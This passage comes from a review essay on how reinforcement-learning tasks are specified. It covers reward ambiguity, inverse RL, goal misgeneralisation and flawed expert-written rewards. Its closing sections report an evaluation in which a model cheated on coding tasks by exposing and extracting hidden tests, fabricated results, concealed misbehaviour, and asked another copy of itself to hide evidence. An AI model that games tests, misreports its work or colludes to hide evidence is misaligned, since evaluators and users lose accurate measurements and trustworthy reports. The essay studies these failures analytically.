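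In addition to the reward that a designer supplies, Li and colleagues trained every policy with penalties for behaviour such as reaching a joint's limit, and with a bonus for moving like a human. These are auxiliary objectives in the earlier sense, except that a designer can't remove them when writing a new task. A designer who asks for a movement unlike a human's will probably get a compromise between that movement and a more human one.

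The agent also has to infer the task from examples. Li and colleagues found that different samples of states could lead to different behaviour for the same reward, and that a few samples produced very poor results on one task. Rare rewards make this worse. If only one state in 1,000 has a reward, a random sample of 100 states misses it about 90% of the time, in which case z is zero and doesn't specify a task. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), which tries to improve zero-shot learning with sparser task representations, also tests the effect of sample size.

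### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

Another way to cover many tasks is to learn a few and combine them. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a room with coffee and to reach a room with a printer. Room A has coffee and room B has a printer, and each is 1 step away. Room C has both but is 10 steps away. If the reward is 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.9 for every step including the last, each task has a value of 0.9.

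For "coffee or printer", the robot can take the larger of the two values, which is correctly 0.9. For "coffee and printer", it might take the smaller one, but this is also 0.9, when the right answer is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The error arises because the two values refer to different rooms. In 2020, Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues solved this by having the agent learn a separate value for each destination:

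| Destination | Coffee | Printer | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The robot goes to room C, which has the largest entry in the last column. If a room may or may not have each of three properties, there are 8 kinds of room and 2⁸ = 256 possible instructions about which kinds are acceptable. The agent needs to learn only a few of these instructions. The properties and the environment stay fixed.

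The calculation also assumes that the outcome of each move is predictable. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two rooms with equal probability, and one room has coffee while the other has a printer. Taking the lift is worth at most 0.5 for "coffee" and 0.5 for "printer", but it always satisfies "coffee or printer". The larger of the two separate values therefore underestimates the value of the combined task.

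Li and colleagues combined tasks more simply, by adding the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms, and their robot did both at once. However, the robot also earns some reward for doing only one of them, so a sum isn't equivalent to "and". A forward-backward model could use the product of the two rewards instead, since both conditions concern the same moment. This wouldn't work for delivering coffee and mail, which happen at different times.

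### Policies that take a formula

Formulas in linear temporal logic can describe such sequences. A policy conditioned on formulas works with a fixed environment, a fixed list of events and a function that labels each state with its events. New tasks are formulas that use those events. Some methods feed the whole formula to a neural network. An earlier (2025) version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach because the policy has to learn what operators such as "until" mean.

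The alternative is to let a program handle the logic. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) translates the formula into an automaton and searches it for routes to acceptance. Each step on a route becomes a subgoal with something to reach and things to avoid. For "fetch coffee, then take it to the office, and never break anything", the robot must first reach the coffee machine and then the office, avoiding breakages during both steps. The policy trains only on randomly chosen subgoals, so it can follow a formula it has never seen. If the robot doesn't reach a subgoal in time, it switches to another route through the automaton.

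Encoding subgoals directly takes n + 2ⁿ bits for n events, which is 37 bits for five events and 1,034 for ten. Guo and colleagues avoid this growth in environments where each kind of place has its own sensor of the same type. For example, each sensor might measure the distance to regions of one colour in 360 directions. The policy then needs only 720 numbers, however many colours there are. These are the 360 readings for the colour it must reach and, for each direction, the shortest distance to any colour it must avoid.

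They tested the method in several navigation-style environments and report that it substantially outperformed earlier methods on unseen formulas, including one that gives the policy a whole sequence of subgoals. This is somewhat surprising, because working on one subgoal at a time can be short-sighted. Suppose a robot must bring coffee to the office. One coffee machine is 2 steps from the robot but 20 from the office, and another is 5 steps from both. A robot that goes to the nearest machine takes 22 steps instead of 10. White's taxi was short-sighted in a similar way when it picked up its passenger facing the wrong way.

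Jackermeier and colleagues keep the sequence and add an attention mechanism so that the policy can consider future subgoals. They also report better results than existing methods. Looking ahead should help most when the choice of one subgoal affects how hard the next is to reach, while a policy that handles one subgoal at a time has a simpler problem to learn. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, instead attach structured information to each automaton state, which the policy uses as its description of the task. Their translation builds the automaton only as the agent needs it.

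### Instructions in ordinary language

Language allows the widest range of tasks. Vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction, learn from human demonstrations. Li and colleagues explain that this works for handling objects but doesn't carry over directly to whole-body humanoid control, because no large datasets record the required actions. *RL Zero* (Harshit Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) connects language to a model trained without rewards. A video generator produces a video of the instructed behaviour, and the agent imitates it. Software agents also receive their tasks as text, but with web pages or files in place of camera images.

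A user can write a sentence that asks for both deliveries or neither, sets a limit, or tells a robot to keep a way back open. But the agent learns what sentences mean from its training examples, and the format doesn't guarantee that it will act correctly on a new one. Evaluation is also harder, because someone has to judge whether the agent has followed a sentence, whereas a program can check a trajectory against a reward or a formula.

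### New surroundings and missing data

All of these methods assume that the environment stays as it was during training, or changes only in ways the agent can observe. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. One simulated robot moved through random mazes, with 30 for training and 20 new ones. Another walked in wind, with 16 directions for training and 4 new ones. They compared a standard forward-backward model, a version given a label for the current environment, and their own version, which infers the environment from a short record of random exploration. The scores are averages, and higher is better.

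| Model | Training mazes | New mazes | Training winds | New winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| With an environment label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| With an inferred environment | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The standard model did no better in the mazes than an agent that moved at random. It averages its predictions over all the environments in the data. If the left door is open in half of the mazes and the right door in the other half, the model rates both equally in every maze. The label solves this for familiar mazes, but the label of a new maze gives the model no information. Inferring the environment works much better, though the agent has to explore first. In the mazes, this method performed poorly when the record was shorter than one episode of 100 steps.

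Forward-backward models also depend on effective exploration, as *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two targets. The remaining data contained enough information to reach both, but after a million training steps the standard model still overestimated the value of moves that weren't in the data and reached neither. A version that lowers its value estimates for such moves reached both. Jeen also found that noisy observations can make a model misidentify the task, because it calculates z from the states it observes.

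Real datasets are often small and repetitive, so this problem matters more in practice than on standard benchmarks. Collecting better data later may not fix a model. In one of Jeen's experiments, models trained first on poor data and then on good data did no better than models trained on the good data from the start.

### Constraints and coverage

Even a perfect forward-backward model can miss the best policy for a constraint, because it produces a policy for each reward, and deterministic policies are enough for that. If a robot is allowed to take a risk half of the time, the best policy is to decide at random, with equal probability, whether to take it. That policy may not be among those the model produces. Bagatella and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus during training so that the model also learns random policies.

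They compared the two kinds of model in a simple environment where the agent picks a point and stays there. For each objective, they drew 1,024 values of z, predicted how well each would do and ran the one with the best prediction. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Objective | Standard model | Model with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
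| Exploring evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The result for the constraint has a margin of ±0.52, so it shows little more than that the new model sometimes succeeded. The result for exploration is much more reliable, with a margin of ±0.01. Bagatella and colleagues also prove that, with exact training, for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure, some z gives a nearly optimal policy. The agent must still search for that z. As in Zahavy and colleagues' method, the reward behind z is a means of finding a policy, and the designer states the task separately.

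Guo and colleagues have an easier case because their constraints forbid certain events outright. They train the policy first to keep its worst future violation at zero wherever possible, and only then to reach the subgoal. Their method therefore doesn't need a weight for trading safety against speed, but it doesn't cover constraints that limit an average.

### Is it the format or the data?

Two results suggest that some of the progress comes from factors other than the format. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the forward-backward factorisation and improves results by changing the network architectures. Bobrin and colleagues found that results improved rapidly up to 25 training environments and hardly at all after that.

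Hindsight relabelling is the clearest case of a gain from the format itself. Separating the task from the environment lets the agent get more training examples from the same experience. The evidence for unseen tasks is less direct. Bobrin and colleagues' environment label distinguishes environments perfectly but still fails on new ones, so a task input probably has to show how a new task resembles the old ones, as weights on features and formulas do.

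A fair test would give three agents the same transitions, network size and training time. One would use a separate network for each task, another a single network with the task's number as input, and the third a single network with a description of the task as input, such as its weights or formula. Any advantage of the numbered agent over the separate networks on familiar tasks would come from sharing one network across tasks. On new tasks, the researcher could count how many practice attempts the numbered agent needs to match the agent with the description. An imitation learner given the same descriptions would be a useful fourth agent. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) already compares imitation with value-based methods when the task is a goal. If the numbered agent needed 1,000 attempts after training on a small dataset and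 only 10 after training on one a hundred times larger, more data would be replacing most of what the description provides.

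## Where behaviour and data leave the task undetermined

Even when a reward, a goal or a formula can state a task exactly, an agent may have to infer the task from examples, either by watching someone perform it or by collecting rewards in a limited set of situations. Several tasks can fit the same examples yet call for quite different behaviour in new situations.

### A reward that explains everything

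Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The learner looks for a reward under which the expert's actions are optimal. A reward of 0 for every transition always works, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal.

The learner can rule out the zero reward by assuming more about the expert, for example that they take every optimal action at least some of the time. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so it can't explain an expert who never walks into the fire. But *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards may still fit the same behaviour. A recent review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the algorithms in this field as different principles for picking one reward from the set that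 fits, which means the choice within that set depends on the algorithm rather than the expert.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because scaling a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds a third such change, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

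Suppose a robot can take a lift that goes to room x or room y with equal probability, or take the stairs for a reward of 1.5. The episode ends on arrival. One reward function gives 2 in room x and 0 in room y, and another gives 1 in both. The lift has an expected reward of 1 under either function, so every policy has the same expected return under both. In either case, the robot should take the stairs.

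Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment with a given discount exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other. Rewards in states that the agent can never reach make no difference to any policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts part of this another way. A bonus is harmless to add, whatever the original reward, exactly when all policies are optimal under the bonus alone, as they are under the zero reward.

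Many more changes are possible if only the optimal policies have to stay the same, because the other policies can then change places.

### What different kinds of data reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined even if the learner had an unlimited amount of it. The last column shows whether the data would distinguish the two rewards for the lift.

| Data from one environment | What it leaves open | Distinguishes 2 and 0 from 1 and 1? |
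|---|---|---|
| An expert who takes all optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| An expert who makes mistakes at known rates | Shaping and redistribution over next states | No |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Scale, and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with errors at known rates | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |
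| Comparisons of parts of trajectories, with errors at known rates | Nothing | Yes |
| Comparisons of parts of trajectories, without errors | Scale, and in some environments much more | Yes |

None of these sources reveals anything about rewards for transitions that can't happen in the environment.

An expert's mistakes help show how much better one option is than another, because people make large mistakes less often than small ones. If the expert's choices follow the standard model, in which the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with its advantage, an option that is better by 1 is chosen 73% of the time and one that is better by 2 is chosen 88% of the time. The learner can estimate the size of the difference from these frequencies. An expert who never errs picks the better option every time in both cases, so error-free comparisons give only the order of the options,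 which isn't enough to choose between gambles.

Demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards for the lift because the expert controls only whether to take it, not where it goes. A person's preference between a trip that ended in room x and one that ended in room y does distinguish them. Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open, but Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar things open.

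These results also assume that the learner has the right model of the expert. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the standard noisy model still recovers the correct ranking if it misjudges how noisy the expert is, but not if it makes any other kind of error, such as assuming the wrong discount. A learner that assumes the expert is always optimal recovers the correct ranking only if its model is exactly right. This is a serious limitation with human experts, whose behaviour doesn't match either model exactly.

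### When the environment changes

Suppose the lift starts going to room x 90% of the time. The robot should take the lift under the reward of 2 and 0, where the lift is now worth 1.8, but should take the stairs under the reward of 1 and 1, where the lift is still worth 1. If the designer wants the reward of 1 and 1 but the robot has learned 2 and 0, it takes the lift and loses a third of the reward it could have earned. No demonstration in the original building could have revealed this error, but comparing trips to the two rooms would have.

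Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be of any size. If the transition probabilities for an action change at all, a redistribution of reward that was undetectable under the old probabilities can give the action any average reward. For example, rewards of 4,951 in room x and −4,949 in room y average 1 when the rooms are equally likely, but 100 when room x has a probability of 51%.

This worst case depends on extreme rewards. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 2, the lift is worth between 0.98 and 1.02 at 51%, so a small change in the building can cause only a small error. Limiting the size of rewards is therefore a useful safeguard against such changes, though it wouldn't have prevented the mistake at 90%.

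*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that rewards that differ only by shaping, by contrast, remain equivalent when the transition probabilities change. This requires the reward to depend on the next state. Suppose the robot carries on after leaving the lift, the discount is 0.9, and room x has a potential of 1 while every other state has 0. Shaping then adds 0.9 when the robot arrives in room x and subtracts 1 when it acts there. A learner whose rewards depend only on the state and action has to give the lift the average bonus, which is 0.45 if the lift leads to room x 50% of the time. This cancels the expected discounted loss from acting in room x. If the probability rises to 90%, that loss becomes 0.81 but the bonus is still 0.45, so the lift looks 0.36 worse than it is.

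Changing the discount can also cause problems. If the potential of room x is −100, the robot loses 90 on entering and gains 100 on leaving. These cancel at a discount of 0.9, but at 0.99 they leave a net gain of 9.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that receives rewards directly can face a similar ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places.

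The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would get stuck or die.

This behaviour fits the goal "reach the wall" as well as "go right", since the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the wall, and it went through all 114 times it got there. The agent's second network, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the two networks had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

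Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

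### Ambiguous, or correct but learned wrongly

Unlike the lift's specification, CoinRun's is unambiguous, because the designer's reward gives 10 for the coin wherever it is. The ambiguity comes only from the training levels, where reaching the coin always means reaching the end of the level. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward itself is undetermined.

When an agent behaves badly, scoring it on the reward the designer wrote can often distinguish a wrong reward from goal misgeneralisation. The agent scores well if the reward is wrong and badly if it has misgeneralised the goal.

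The test works only if the written reward covers the new situation. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted lines, but a reward for yellow lines doesn't specify the reward for red ones. This seems closer to an ambiguous specification, because even an agent that had learned the reward perfectly would have to guess.

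*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from one that diverges substantially elsewhere, training can produce an agent that pursues the other goal. Which goal an agent learns depends on its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback.

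### Language models

Recent reviews apply the same distinction to language models, though with less direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates a badly specified goal with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It still uses the coin example for goal misgeneralisation. *Institutional AI* (2026) mentions a test in which Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, evaluated expressions and could ask for the values of variables. When an expression had no variables, Gopher still asked redundant questions, as if it had learned that it must always ask something.

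*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to reward each step of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The survey finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where one can check each step, and doesn't show that this method detects an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

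The coin experiment remains more convincing evidence of goal misgeneralisation than these examples, because the experimenters knew the reward and the coincidence in training, and changed only the position of the coin. With a language model trained on human approval, it is much harder to establish that the reward was correct.

### Varying the environment

The obvious remedy is to train in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such situations an agent needs. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to wrong behaviour in 1% of training situations, an agent that always pursues that goal loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore never correct the goal.

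In three small maze games, agents were trained on a fixed random mixture of levels. To learn the intended goal rather than a proxy, they needed levels that distinguish the two to make up about 10% of the mixture in two games and 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so the required share depends on the game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary keeps selecting them. If the adversary chose the levels with the lowest return instead, it could fill the training with unsolvable mazes. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise in any mixture of the available levels.

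Practical versions of the method were usually more robust than random mixtures. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded when the cheese had moved in only 1% of levels. The most flexible adversary, given the exact regret, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of rare levels tested, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate regret from the best return seen so far, it did worse than random training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to produce them.

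*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different solution, an agent called ACE that generalised correctly after it continued to learn in the test levels without rewards. This test is easier than Langosco and colleagues', in which the agent had never seen a level with a moved coin.

Variety also helps with inferring rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not identify the reward needed in another. In the lift example, an expert with known error rates reveals that the lift is worth 1 in the first building and 1.8 in the second, if the learner knows that the stairs are worth 1.5. Writing a and b for the rewards in rooms x and y,

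0.5a + 0.5b = 1

0.9a + 0.1b = 1.8

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 0. An expert who never makes mistakes reveals only that the lift is worth less than 1.5 in one building and more than 1.5 in the other.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to gather the most informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The method estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain and picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on those parts.

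The tests used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner could collect 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and its largest loss was then measured across 1,000 new ones. Losses in the table are multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree.

| How the learner used its demonstrations | Even set | Uneven set |
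|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing the most informative environment | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Inferred a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied the expert's actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments carefully mattered mainly when some were much more informative than others. A reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert, even though transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

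In a second test with 100 mazes, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was better than another.

If part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, no demonstrations in those environments can reveal it. Villin and colleagues prove that this leaves an error that more data can't reduce. Their guarantees assume that the expert's noise level is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They tested only small tabular environments.

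### Keeping several rewards in mind

If the evidence can't settle on one reward, the agent can keep a probability distribution over all the candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) does this for a reward that a designer has written by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that the designer chose it because it worked well in the training environment:

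P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the resulting behaviour)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Suppose the designer writes a reward of 1 for both rooms when the lift is equally likely to go to either. The robot considers three pairs of true rewards for rooms x and y equally likely: 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Whatever the robot does in this building, its expected return is the same under all three, so the written reward gives no reason to favour any of them. If the lift then starts going to room x 90% of the time, the robot knows that the expected reward from taking the lift could be 1.8, 1 or 0.2.

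The robot still has to decide what to do with this knowledge. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer has written separately for several environments, and maximises the expected reward under the distribution. Because expected return is linear in the rewards, this is the same as maximising one average reward, which here is 1 in both rooms. The robot then acts as if it were certain of that average. If the stairs were worth 0.9 instead of 1.5, it would take the lift, despite a one-in-three chance that the lift is worth only 0.2. A robot that judged each option by its worst case would take the stairs. The distribution therefore changes behaviour only if the robot is cautious, or can ask a question or gather more evidence before it acts.

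The method also takes a lot of computation, because turning the formula into probabilities requires a sum over every reward the designer could have written, along with the behaviour each would produce. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method needs a prior distribution over true rewards. If the designer cares about something that none of the candidate rewards measures, such as noise in the stairwell, the robot will not consider it, however much evidence it receives.

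## Where designers and instructions leave the task unclear

Studies have found that experts often write the wrong reward even when a simple Markov reward can specify the task exactly. This supports the caution in *Inverse Reward Design* about taking a written reward literally. With language models, a written request, a grader and a training reward each specify part of the task, and these parts may conflict.

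### Thirty experts and one small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly doctoral students, to train an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and must then return to the water before it can eat again. The task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

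The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Nearly all the experts (97%) added rewards or penalties that the task didn't need. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout.

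One expert assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns roughly 0.45 per step. An agent that makes trips to the food earns roughly 0.6 per step if the food is 3 steps away, but only 0.4 if it is 9 steps away, because the agent spends more time walking and often has to turn back. When the food is 9 steps away, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

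Most experts (83%) set reward values by judging how good each situation was on its own, and only about 30% discussed how rewards add up. Being hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty, but a positive reward for being only hungry also encourages the agent to stay hungry.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works with one algorithm works with another. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked them by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order. One expert-written reward kept agents fed for an average of 232,055 steps out of a million with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

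A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well uses the same numbers to state the task and to compensate for the algorithm's weaknesses. Anyone who reuses the reward with another algorithm inherits those adjustments as if they were part of the task. Among 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test ignored which algorithm each expert had chosen, so some of the 15 may just have picked a worse reward rather than one overfitted to their algorithm.

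Trial and error is normal practice. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used it for their most recent reward.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details. For nine papers, they could compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed got the higher return.

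The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but favoured driving even when the risk of a crash was too high. Knox and colleagues measured this by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which favours driving if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would still be better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

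One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A low penalty can also help early in training, when an agent that crashes often might otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting low and raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. Eight of the ten papers clearly included shaping rewards, but none explicitly separated them from the true reward.

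### Newer studies of people and language models

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues offer designers a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person picks the better trajectory in each of several pairs, and the coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with those choices. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the person and the reward agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 12 agreements in 15 pairs give 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41% more successful at choosing a reward that trained a good agent.

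In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of videos, an expert's preference in each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

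The groups are too small to measure the benefit precisely, but the lower figure has a standard error of 0.20, which is possible with five people only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Four of these five practitioners therefore failed to write a usable reward, even though they were given its eight components and could check it against an expert's preferences.

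Language models can now write the rewards instead. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 paper from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether the agents had completed the task and whether they had done it in the expected way.

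Of 67 policies trained on walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs scored similarly well by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the problem was in the reward and not just the training. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

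The study was very small, with two raters, both from the research team. Its conclusion about walking is still convincing, because few people would think the designer wanted backwards hopping.

### Automatic checks and written rubrics

Suppose a developer asks a language model to fix a function that gives wrong dates in leap years, and to change nothing else. An automatic check runs 20 tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The model can earn the reward by correcting the function, by adding a special case for each test, or, if it has access, by editing the tests. The check doesn't test other dates or whether the model changed anything else.

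A rubric is a list of written criteria, each worth some number of points, that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. Rubrics can cover work that a program can't easily check, such as a summary of a medical report. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for the correct dose and 3 for style. A well-written summary with the correct diagnosis but the wrong dose gets 7 points, the same as a badly written one that gets both right. Any weighted sum lets points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, so this rubric lets good style offset a dangerous error, whether or not its author intended that.

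Rubrics also omit whatever their author didn't list, and graders can reward only what they can see. If an answer claims that its author checked the dose against the original report, a grader without that report can't tell whether this is true. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one case of the same problem, in which a model graded video clips where the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed only when they inspected the clips themselves.

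Research & Development World reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A fabricated result could satisfy a rubric that requires a result if the grader can't repeat the experiment.

### One set of runs, three scores

In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested the model on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

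METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated horizon depends on how one counts these attempts:

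| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successful cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is then below, at or above 20 hours, respectively.

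In White's terms, the three rows have the same environment, policy and trajectories, and differ only in the reward for a cheating attempt. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the task asks, which is what matters to someone who wants to rely on its work, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can obtain a pass.

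Discarding the attempts overestimates honest ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Unclear instructions may be part of the problem, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A model that conceals what it did probably understood the request. The evaluation doesn't establish whether flawed training rewards, goal misgeneralisation or something else caused this behaviour.

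### Which gaps a richer formalism would close

Sometimes the instructions contain a limit that the reward leaves out. For instance, they might forbid the model from looking at hidden tests while the reward depends only on the final answer. A reward machine can fix this by entering a failed state when the model opens the tests, and constrained training can limit how often the model opens them. Both methods require a reliable way to detect the violation.

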